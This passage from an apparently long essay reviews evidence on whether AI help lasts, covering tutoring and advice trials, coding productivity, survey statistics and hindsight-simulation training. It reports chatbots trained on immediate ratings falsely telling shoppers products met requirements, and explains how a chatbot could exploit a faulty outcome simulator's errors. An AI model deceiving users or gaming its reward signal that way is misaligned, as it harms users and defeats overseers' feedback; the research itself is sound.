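A British trial found a smaller fall. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, Google's model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who were using Eedi's online maths platform at five schools. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others chatted with a tutor. The tutor, chosen at random, was either a person working alone or LearnLM with a person approving or changing each message before the pupil saw it. The pupils then tried the same question again and later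 moved on to the next topic.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the same question straight afterwards | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over the hints fell from 27.6 percentage points to 10.0, and the human tutors' lead fell from 25.8 to 4.5. Some of that fall was inevitable, because correcting an answer just after discussing it is much easier than applying the idea to a new topic.

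By contrast, LearnLM's lead over the human tutors grew from 1.8 points on the early measure to 5.5 on the later one. More than nine in ten pupils corrected their answer with either kind of tutor, so the early measure could show little difference between them. The later result may reflect a difference that the early measure could not detect. But its 95% interval ran from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's, and the LearnLM team estimated a 93.6% chance that LearnLM was really better.

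The human supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with few or no changes. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace before the pupil lost patience. LearnLM tended to ask pupils to explain an answer they had just got right, and one tutor described the typical reaction as "Can I go now?" Training a model on ratings given at that moment might well teach it to stop asking, even if the questions were helping. The trial can't confirm this, because only 27 pupils answered the survey at the end. Tutored pupils rated the help 3.9 out of 5 and those given hints rated it 3.6, but there were too few answers to tell the scores apart.

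Other education studies have compared what students feel with what they learn. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of research on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Students often reported better experiences with AI but didn't learn more. In studies of undergraduates in the United States and Germany, for instance, AI made data analysis, programming or study by conversation feel better or less laborious, but the students learned no more.

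This is the nearest AI equivalent to the evidence on teaching evaluations, although it is milder. Students of the better-rated teachers at the Air Force Academy seemed to do worse later, whereas the better-liked tool in these studies made no difference to learning. Less pleasant methods don't always teach better, either. Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave them the right answer and an explanation than when it withheld the answer and offered encouragement and hints.

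The follow-up periods are short. Where Walker and colleagues report that gains lasted, the later test came three days to a week after the first. At a university, that would be closer to a quiz the next week than to results in the follow-on course.

An exam can't measure the results of personal advice, so researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute asked people how their lives were going. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later.

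About 76% of those who had discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, which had also received tips from the chatbot. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Yet the advice did no more for people's wellbeing than a chat about hobbies did.

| Measure | Straight afterwards | Two to three weeks later |
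|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of the advice group relative to the hobby group | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| 95% interval | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The figures are changes from the start of the study on a scale that combines several questionnaires. The first impression was slightly against the advice, probably because talking about a bad marriage is less enjoyable than talking about gardening. The difference later disappeared rather than turning positive, as it would have if the advice had worked like a demanding teacher whose students benefit in the end.

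Luettgau and colleagues also asked people at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it were about one point more positive on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is, so a later rating can reflect the person as much as the help.

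The trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so there was no way to tell how either would have fared without one. Twenty minutes of very good advice about a job application might also get someone an interview without changing their answers to questionnaires about anxiety and mood. Nor could the trial have found much harm, because a filter replaced dangerous replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply.

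In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each stage of software development, from writing the first line of code to having a product that somebody uses. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

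| What they counted | Output compared with similar programmers before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A programmer who says that AI has transformed how much code they write is right, and so is a manager who says that the company releases only a little more software. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If we give the two equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of a stage is

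Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort available to deal with it. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. With X and H both at 1, output is also 1. If AI triples the incoming code and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%, because people can't review it any faster.

A smaller effect on releases than on code is therefore weak evidence that the code was bad. Marking down an assistant's answer because the company's reviewers were busy that month would be unfair. Releases are useful for judging what AI does for a business, but they are a poor signal for training an assistant on individual answers.

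The earlier gains did not show up in app use. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were appearing in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

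Evidence from inside companies suggests that quality explains part of the loss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, also found that only part of the gain in coding speed carried through to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Busier reviewers would explain the longer reviews, but not why more of the code needed fixing.

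### Where early gains held up

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a benefit of AI use that lasted a week. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without it.

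The students who had been allowed to use AI outscored the others by 7.2 percentage points on the first test and by 3.9 points on the second. The others averaged 56.3% and 50.0%. The gain fell from 0.28 to 0.21 standard deviations, so about three-quarters of it remained. The students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote better unaided essays, by 0.24 standard deviations.

First impressions were right in this case. Students with access to AI enjoyed the work more, and 88% of those who used it found it helpful. When Contractor and Reyes asked them at the end how much AI had changed their test scores, their guesses came close to the measured effect. Students without access overestimated how much AI would have helped them.

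The contrast with the Turkish experiment may come from how students used the tool. About 61% of the Middlebury users mainly worked with the chatbot, for example by asking it to explain things, while another 9% mainly had it write for them. The students in this second group handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write alone. That fits the Turkish result, but the group had only about seven students, and they chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. The time limit may also matter, because all the Middlebury students studied for about the same time, whereas a student at home can use the time AI saves to do something else.

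Walker and colleagues describe another early gain that lasted. American high-school students who used an interactive AI tool had a better experience than those who used a digital textbook, and scored higher on tests given immediately and several days later.

The best evidence on code that lasts comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set its target in merged pull requests per engineer, and that number nearly doubled by the tenth month. The extra pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, which suggests that programmers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

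He and colleagues then found that the share of merged changes that programmers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. On this measure, AI-assisted code was no worse than the code it replaced. But there were twice as many changes, so there were also about twice as many reversals. The company had given its staff unlimited AI tools and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

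The flat revert rate is less reassuring for two reasons. First, the AI-written share of pull requests rose fastest after November 2025 and the study ended the following April, so faults that are slow to appear had little time to show up in much of that code. Second, programmers revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, automated reviewers had come to cover more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Some faults that a reviewer would once have caught may still be in the company's software.

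## What does waiting cost in noise, money and time?

Waiting longer would expose more of these hidden faults. But the longer a company waits, the fewer users it can still reach, and the more their results depend on things other than the AI's help.

### How many people a comparison needs

As an illustration, suppose a company randomly gives students one of two assistants and compares their exam results a term later. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. The number of people it needs for each assistant is

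n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people each. A difference of 0.05, the effect that Carrell and West found for a good calculus teacher, takes about 6,270. If only 30% of people answer the follow-up, the company has to recruit about 20,900 for each assistant.

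The company can study fewer students if it adjusts for how well they did on an earlier test. If scores on that test have a correlation of 0.7 with exam scores, it needs about half as many students.

Some outcomes are much noisier than exam results. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the typical confidence interval for the return on the advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. Spending varies so much between customers that its standard deviation is often ten times the average. With that much variation, by the formula above, detecting a 5% rise in average spending would take about 630,000 people in each group.

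### When the noisier measure is better

A second illustration shows why a company might want later results despite the noise. Suppose it is estimating how much better one assistant is than another. Immediate ratings overstate the more agreeable assistant's advantage by 0.1, and each rating has a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). A later measure has no bias, but its variance is 4 and the company gets only one later result for every ten ratings. With n ratings, the expected squared errors are

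immediate ratings: 0.1² + 1/n

later results: 4 / (n/10) = 40/n

| Immediate ratings | Later results | Squared error of ratings | Squared error of later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0110 | 0.0400 |
| 3,900 | 390 | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |

The later measure is more accurate once the company has more than 3,900 ratings. Averaging removes noise but not bias, so collecting another 96,000 ratings hardly improves the first estimate. A popular assistant can easily get that many.

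The threshold depends heavily on the bias. If the bias were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the later measure would need 15,600 ratings to catch up. The company won't know the size of the bias until it has some later results to compare with the ratings.

The later measure may also be biased. With a bias of 0.08, it would become more accurate than the earlier measure only after about 10,800 ratings, and with a bias of 0.1 or more it never would.

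### People who don't answer

The most likely source of such a bias is a difference between the people who answer a follow-up and those who don't. Suppose two assistants each have 1,000 users and help 500 of them. With the first assistant, 30% of users answer the follow-up whether or not it helped them. With the second, 40% of the people it helped answer but only 20% of the others do, perhaps because many disappointed users have closed their accounts. Both assistants get 300 answers, but the first appears to have helped 50% of its users and the second 67%.

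Checking that each group lost the same number of people would not reveal the problem. *Attrition in Randomized Control Trials*, a review of experiments in development economics, found that many studies largely ignored dropouts when both groups had lost similar shares of their participants.

METR had a version of this problem in its second experiment with programmers. Many held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR has considered assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI. That would partly solve the problem of withheld tasks, but more programmers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect a difference.

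Long follow-up doesn't always lose many participants. *Post-trial follow-up methodology in large randomised controlled trials* (Llewellyn-Bennett, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 65 medical and surgical trials that followed people for between 1 and 20 years after the trial ended. The trials that reported their losses had lost between 0 and 22% of participants. But many of them tracked deaths or illnesses through official records, which doesn't require anyone to answer a questionnaire, and about half of the 65 did not report their losses.

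An online survey is a closer comparison for an AI company. Mamey, Schrager and colleagues (2023), in *Nominal Versus Realized Costs of Recruiting and Retaining a National Sample*, recruited American teenagers through social media and referrals. Of the 2,558 who gave usable answers to the first survey, 1,076 joined the follow-up study and 912 (36% of the original group) gave usable answers 18 months later. That is not far above the 30% in the first illustration. Most of the loss came before the follow-up began. Most of those who joined stayed, helped by gift cards and a monthly prize draw.

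### Which conversation made the difference?

An exam result doesn't show which of a student's conversations with an assistant helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose a term's help raises exam results by 0.2 standard deviations and 50 conversations contribute equally. Each conversation then adds 0.004 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 980,000 students in each group to detect the effect of leaving one out.

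The same problem arises within a single task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an AI agent may take from ten to more than a hundred turns before it gets a reward. In one programming test, the average was about 64. Simple training methods give every step the same credit, so when an attempt fails, a mistake on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of good moves that followed it. Over many attempts, good moves should appear more often in successes than in failures, but finding them this way is slow.

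Some methods try to divide the credit more precisely. RUDDER, an older method, credits the decisions that made the final result predictable. *TRACE* (2026) adds feedback after each turn, so an agent can learn from useful progress even when the attempt fails. But Zhang warns that such estimates are only predictions until someone checks them against what happens when the agent acts differently.

Zhang also proves that it can be impossible to tell from conversation records even whether advice helped or hurt. Suppose an assistant tells half its users to revise with flashcards and the other half to practise on past papers, choosing by something the records leave out, and everyone passes the exam. If the flashcard users would have failed with past papers and the others would have passed either way, flashcards are the better advice on average. If instead the past-paper users would have failed with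 flashcards and the others would have passed either way, flashcards are the worse advice. The records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them won't help.

One solution is to return to the same starting point and try something else. Researchers can do this with a program in a test environment, but not with a student who has already sat the exam. A company can instead vary the advice at random between users. This shows which advice works better on average, but not how the advice affected any particular person.

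### Good advice and bad luck

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave the doctor's decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the odds in both versions, and Baron and Hershey had reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision.

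Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found larger effects, of about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The students in the original experiment had seen both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the first estimates too small. In the new experiment, the result affected even the ratings of people who said it shouldn't count.

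Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Users often have little idea how an assistant arrived at its advice, so they can reasonably give some weight to the result. But a single result is weak evidence. Suppose good advice works for 70% of people and worse advice for 60%. If a company compares one user of each and trains on whichever advice worked, it will choose the worse advice in 39% of the cases where only one worked.

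Over many users, this kind of luck averages out, but a bias could remain if people blame an adviser more for a bad result than they credit the adviser for a good one. Training on their ratings would then discourage advice that carries some risk, even when the risk is worth taking.

### What follow-up costs in money and privacy

Long follow-up can be very cheap if nobody has to contact the participants. In Llewellyn-Bennett and colleagues' review, the cheapest follow-up used existing records and cost £0.21 per person per year, while the most expensive used clinic appointments and telephone calls and cost $531.53. Only a third of the trials provided financial information, so the usual cost is uncertain. The review found no sign that any method kept more participants than the others, though poor reporting made this hard to judge.

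Records aren't always so cheap. *Long term extension of a randomised controlled trial of probiotics* puts the cost of following participants through their health records at about $80,000, or $200 each. Most of that was for staff time, including about six months of an analyst's work, and a company with millions of users could spread that cost over far more people. The records also left out medicines that people bought privately, and a prescription for an asthma medicine didn't always mean the patient had asthma.

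Surveys cost more because researchers have to find people and usually pay them. Mamey and colleagues spent $29 on each person who gave usable answers to the first survey and about $21 on each usable answer six months later. At those prices, the comparison that needs 6,270 answers for each assistant would cost about $1.5 million for one follow-up. Most of that would go to recruitment, which a company could largely avoid by surveying its existing users.

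Paying people more to answer can be an expensive way to reduce non-response. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* describes a study that offered patients £5 for returning a questionnaire. Each additional response cost almost £50, because many patients who received the £5 would have responded without it.

Linking records also reduces privacy, because the researcher has to know whose records they are. In one American trial in Llewellyn-Bennett and colleagues' review, some records were available only for the 65% of participants with a valid Medicare or Social Security number. To find out whether advice about a marriage had worked, an AI company would have to keep the conversation, know who the user was, and link the conversation to something that happened months later. Users care most about outcomes such as their health,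 pay and relationships, which they are often especially reluctant to let a company track.

Even a voluntary survey can be sensitive. Mamey and colleagues were studying gay, lesbian and bisexual teenagers, some of whom might not have told their families. To take part in the follow-up, the teenagers had to say how the researchers could reach them, and being contacted could have revealed their sexuality to their families. Asking for consent protects people who don't want to take that risk, but the results then leave them out.

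### Learning while the results are still on their way

An assistant has to keep answering questions while its maker waits for results. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much such a delay hurts the performance of a system that learns as it goes. One of its examples is an advertising system that must choose ads for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. The paper measures the loss as regret, which is how much less the system earns than it would have by following the best fixed strategy from the start.

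If conditions stay the same, a late result is as informative as a prompt one, and the delay increases regret by an amount that depends on how many results the system is waiting for at once. But if conditions can change in any way, even the worst possible way, the delay multiplies the limit on regret that Joulani and colleagues can guarantee. Their method for this case runs several copies of the learner, each of which waits for the result of its last decision before making another. With up to 99 results outstanding, the method needs up to 100 copies, so each learns from only about a hundredth of the decisions.

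The table shows the difference, assuming that regret without delay is the square root of the number of decisions. The figures leave out constants and are upper limits, so actual regret could be lower.

| Decisions | No delay | Stable world, 99 results outstanding | Changing world, 99 results outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,100 | 10,000 |

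In the stable world, the delay doubles the regret over 10,000 decisions but adds only about 10% over a million. In the changing world, the regret is ten times as high in both cases.

AI assistants probably fall somewhere in between. The best way to explain fractions changes little from year to year, while advice about a programming tool may be out of date within months. Joulani and colleagues also assume that every result is labelled with the decision it belongs to, but a student's exam result doesn't show which of the 50 conversations before it affected the outcome.

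An AI company may also replace its model before the later results arrive, whereas a calculus teacher whose students struggle the following year is usually still teaching calculus. METR, for instance, first estimated that AI slowed programmers down, and within about a year estimated that it sped them up. Results from an old model may still show which kinds of help work, such as giving hints instead of solutions, but they are a poor guide to whether the new model gives that help.

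### When successes are rare

A simulation avoids some of these problems, because researchers can replay it from any point without waiting months or losing participants. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes simulated a fruit and vegetable wholesaler in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026). An AI agent orders stock each morning for 90 simulated days and is scored on its profit at the end. In some versions, a restaurant that doesn't receive its full order gradually buys less over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by paying extra for emergency supplies.

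Only 3 of the 16 AI models that Bansal and colleagues tested made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule. The researchers looked more closely at nine models in 323 simulated quarters with customers who reacted to missed deliveries. In 21.4% of the quarters, the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. In 3.7%, it also protected all six customers within three days of writing this. Some agents had protected most of their customers early on and had less need to react, so the 3.7% figure makes them look worse than they were. Even so, agents often noticed a delayed consequence but didn't act in time.

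Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took saved mornings from the last month of other models' runs and had Qwen play out the rest of the quarter four times from each. An attempt counted as a win if it ended with more profit than the original run. The training signal for each attempt was

A = (R − R̄) / R̄

where R is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and R̄ is the share of the four attempts that won. With one win, the winner gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3 and each of the others gets −1. With no wins there is nothing to compare, so the researchers set every signal to zero. This happened in 7 of the 16 groups. In another group all four attempts won, which also gave no signal, so half the groups taught the model nothing.

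About a third of the attempts won, but much more effort would be wasted if wins were rarer. If each attempt had a 10% chance of winning, 66% of groups of four would have no winner, and at a 1% chance, 96% would have none. Larger groups would be more likely to include a winner, but each extra attempt requires running the simulation to the end of the quarter again.

Bansal and colleagues first tried scoring individual decisions about restocking onions, which gave the model feedback without waiting for the end of the quarter. The model's scores improved, but its profit over 90 days fell. Large orders of one product could look good that morning while using up cash and storage space that the rest of the business needed.

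After training on the full results, the model lost $1,489 less per quarter than the untrained version on a business it had not seen. The standard error was $1,133, so 12 test quarters for each version were too few to show whether training had raised profit. With the same amount of noise, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size would require about 55 quarters per version. A simulator can produce those quickly, but one real business would need almost 14 years to produce 55 quarters. The change in behaviour was clearer, with the trained model withdrawing protection from customers about once a quarter and the untrained one 5.8 times.

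### Testing an assistant takes fewer results than training it

Noise, expense and delay are a stronger argument against training on later outcomes than against measuring them. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train their model of which messages users would like. Comparing two finished assistants takes about 780 results in total if they differ by 0.2 standard deviations, or about 12,500 if they differ by 0.05. The Turkish school experiment included fewer than a thousand pupils, which was enough to reveal a serious problem.

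A comparison also avoids much of the credit assignment problem. If the company randomly assigns people to assistants, it can compare the groups' results without knowing which conversation helped whom. It still has to account for people who don't answer, and it learns which assistant did better but not what to change in the other. To get equally precise results for each of ten kinds of user, it needs about ten times as many people, and it has to run a new test for each new model.

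## Can a later outcome be predicted or simulated instead of awaited?

An AI company could avoid much of the wait by estimating the outcome. It could have an AI model simulate what happens after a user follows the assistant's advice, and show the result to whoever is rating the advice. Or it could use what it sees in the first days or weeks to predict results months away. Either way, it needs some real outcomes to check its estimates.

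### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

In hindsight simulation, a judge sees a simulated outcome of an AI's advice before rating the advice. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed the method in *RLHS*, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the final version in July 2026.

In one of their examples, a user wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the online shop is 8K. The chatbot can see this in the product details, but the user has to ask. After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot said that options A and C were 8K. After training with simulated outcomes, it said that none were.

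Liang and colleagues score each visit by what the user ends up with. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores

utility = lowest price of any suitable item / price paid

In another of their cases, two of the televisions were 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. When the shop has nothing suitable, the best possible score is 0, which an honest chatbot gets by sending the customer away.

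A judge who rates the advice straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The foresight value is the utility the judge expects at that point, and the hindsight value is the utility according to the simulator:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "option A is 8K", and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility the user can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. The judge assigns each state a probability b(s | z), and the simulator assigns it a probability w(s). The chatbot's words can change the user's actions in both formulas, but they change the probabilities only in the foresight value.

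Suppose the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television is 8K, and the user, who is 90% sure this is true, buys the television. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A simulator that uses the television's true resolution gives a hindsight value of −1. The honest answer is worth 0 on both measures because the user buys nothing. Training therefore favors the lie if it uses the foresight value and the honest answer if it uses the hindsight value.

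### What the training did

Liang and colleagues tested this in three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and a catalogue of online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. The user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and judged the advice.

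For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and kept 1,000 of them to check the training. In each comparison, the simulated user talked to two chatbots and said which gave better service. For immediate ratings, the user judged the chatbots right after the conversations. For "partial hindsight", the user first decided what to buy and learned whether it met the requirement. The researchers also tried "oracle hindsight", in which the user learned everything about all the options.

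The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | What the judge saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the comparisons | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on the comparisons | Simulated outcome as well | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Through a reward model | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Through a reward model | Simulated outcome as well | 0.41 | 0.18 |

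When the model was trained on immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose while utility fell. By the end of training, users were almost perfectly satisfied with advice that left them worse off, on average, than if they had left the shop without buying anything. Using simulated outcomes instead made utility positive with both training methods. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings.

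A utility of 0.18 is still low. If a feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, about 70% of shops have a suitable item, so a perfect adviser would average about 0.7. Satisfaction also fell from nearly 5 out of 5 to about 3.8. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because an honest chatbot often has to disappoint people.

Liang and colleagues then gave the shop-trained versions of Llama-3-8B some standard tests that had nothing to do with shopping.

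| Test | Original model | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting made-up answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Spotting made-up statements in dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Spotting made-up content in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Average over four other tests of made-up content | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Changing answers to suit the user (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
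| Refusing to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The version trained with simulated outcomes did best on all six tests, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to describe televisions. But most of its gains over the original model are small. The first three tests have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 0.5 if half the examples were made up, and even the best version is not far above that. The difference in sycophancy is also slight.

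### How people rated the two chatbots

The study with human raters is more convincing. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks. Half got answers from a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate ratings, and half from one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

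| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, well within what chance would produce with 100 people in each group. A company that compared the chatbots by asking users straight after the conversation would have found no clear difference, although one of them misled people so often that most regretted their decision. The better chatbot also lost almost no immediate approval, unlike the Llama-2 version with its simulated users.

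The participants spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within seconds rather than weeks. They also read answers that the researchers generated in advance, so the study covers many people's reactions to the chatbots' behaviour in only ten situations. Liang and colleagues report very small p-values, which make it unlikely that the difference is due to chance in who took part but are weaker evidence about how the chatbots would behave in other shops.

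### Can an AI benefit from a faulty simulator?

A simulator will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this does little harm because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so "the AI has no incentive to distort them". That independence requires keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise a false claim by the chatbot, such as that option A is 8K, might affect the simulated outcome.

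With that precaution, the chatbot can't cause the simulator to make mistakes, but it can still be rewarded for exploiting mistakes the simulator makes anyway, and the claim doesn't hold for those. In the television example, suppose the true chance that the cheapest set is 8K is zero. If the simulator puts the chance at 30%, the lie is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is less than the 0 for an honest answer. If the simulator puts it at 60%, the lie is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the honest answer. Training would then teach the chatbot to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

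The precaution is also hard to apply to many kinds of advice. For a shop purchase, the simulator needs only a summary such as "bought option B". But if an assistant writes a message to an angry sister, the simulator needs the message itself to predict her reply. The assistant's words are then part of the simulator's prompt, and an assistant could learn to write messages that get a better reply from the simulator than they would from the sister.

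Even an accurately simulated outcome can fail to reveal bad advice. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a user needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them for $950 and option B has them for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only option A was suitable, so the user bought it. The simulated outcome would have confirmed that it had adjustable racks. The user overpaid by $180 and couldn't find out, because partial hindsight covers only the item they bought. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher, but people seldom learn how the alternative would have turned out.

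The researchers also tested a weaker simulator, Llama-2-7B itself, in place of the model ten times its size. When they trained through a reward model, true utility was 0.12 with the smaller simulator and 0.18 with the larger one, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but the task was easy because every product has a fixed list of features that determines whether it suits the user. Nobody has such a list for the effects of leaving a job, and a simulator's errors about those effects may all be in the same direction.

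Liang and colleagues also prove that showing a judge more of the future brings the rating closer to one based on the whole future. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, a judge who sees N steps can be off by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 31% of that difference after 10 steps and about 1% after 40. The proof covers only the error from stopping a simulation too early, so it does not limit the error from a simulation that is wrong.

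Finally, the training used a simulated judge. The researchers checked it by asking 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The judge preferred the same chatbot as most people in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. However, a judge that agreed with the majority only 85% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in five. Using the majority view also hides how much people disagreed. Liang and colleagues suggest that later versions should simulate outcomes for users with different tastes and attitudes to risk.

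### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

Statisticians have a method that relies on records of real people instead of a simulated user. A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use to predict an outcome that arrives later. Doctors, for instance, may use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction:

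index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the average later outcome (Y) among people with the same early measurements (S) and the same background (X), which is what the researcher knew about them beforehand. A researcher works it out from old records that include the later outcomes. In a new experiment, the researcher calculates the index for everyone and subtracts the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

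The prediction is correct if three things are true. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements, called surrogates, must have the same relationship to later outcomes in the old records as in the new experiment. And the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the surrogates, so that once we know someone's early measurements, also knowing whether they got the treatment would not improve our prediction. Statisticians call this last condition the surrogacy assumption.

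A homework assistant could easily break this assumption. Suppose that, in past years, each extra point on practice problems went with half a mark more on the exam. A new assistant raises practice scores by 10 points, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 marks. But it does this partly by giving pupils the answers, and their exam marks fall by 3. The prediction is 8 marks too high because the assistant also affects exam marks by doing the pupils' thinking for them, and the practice score doesn't measure that effect. In Bastani and colleagues' Turkish experiment, practice scores also rose while exam scores fell.

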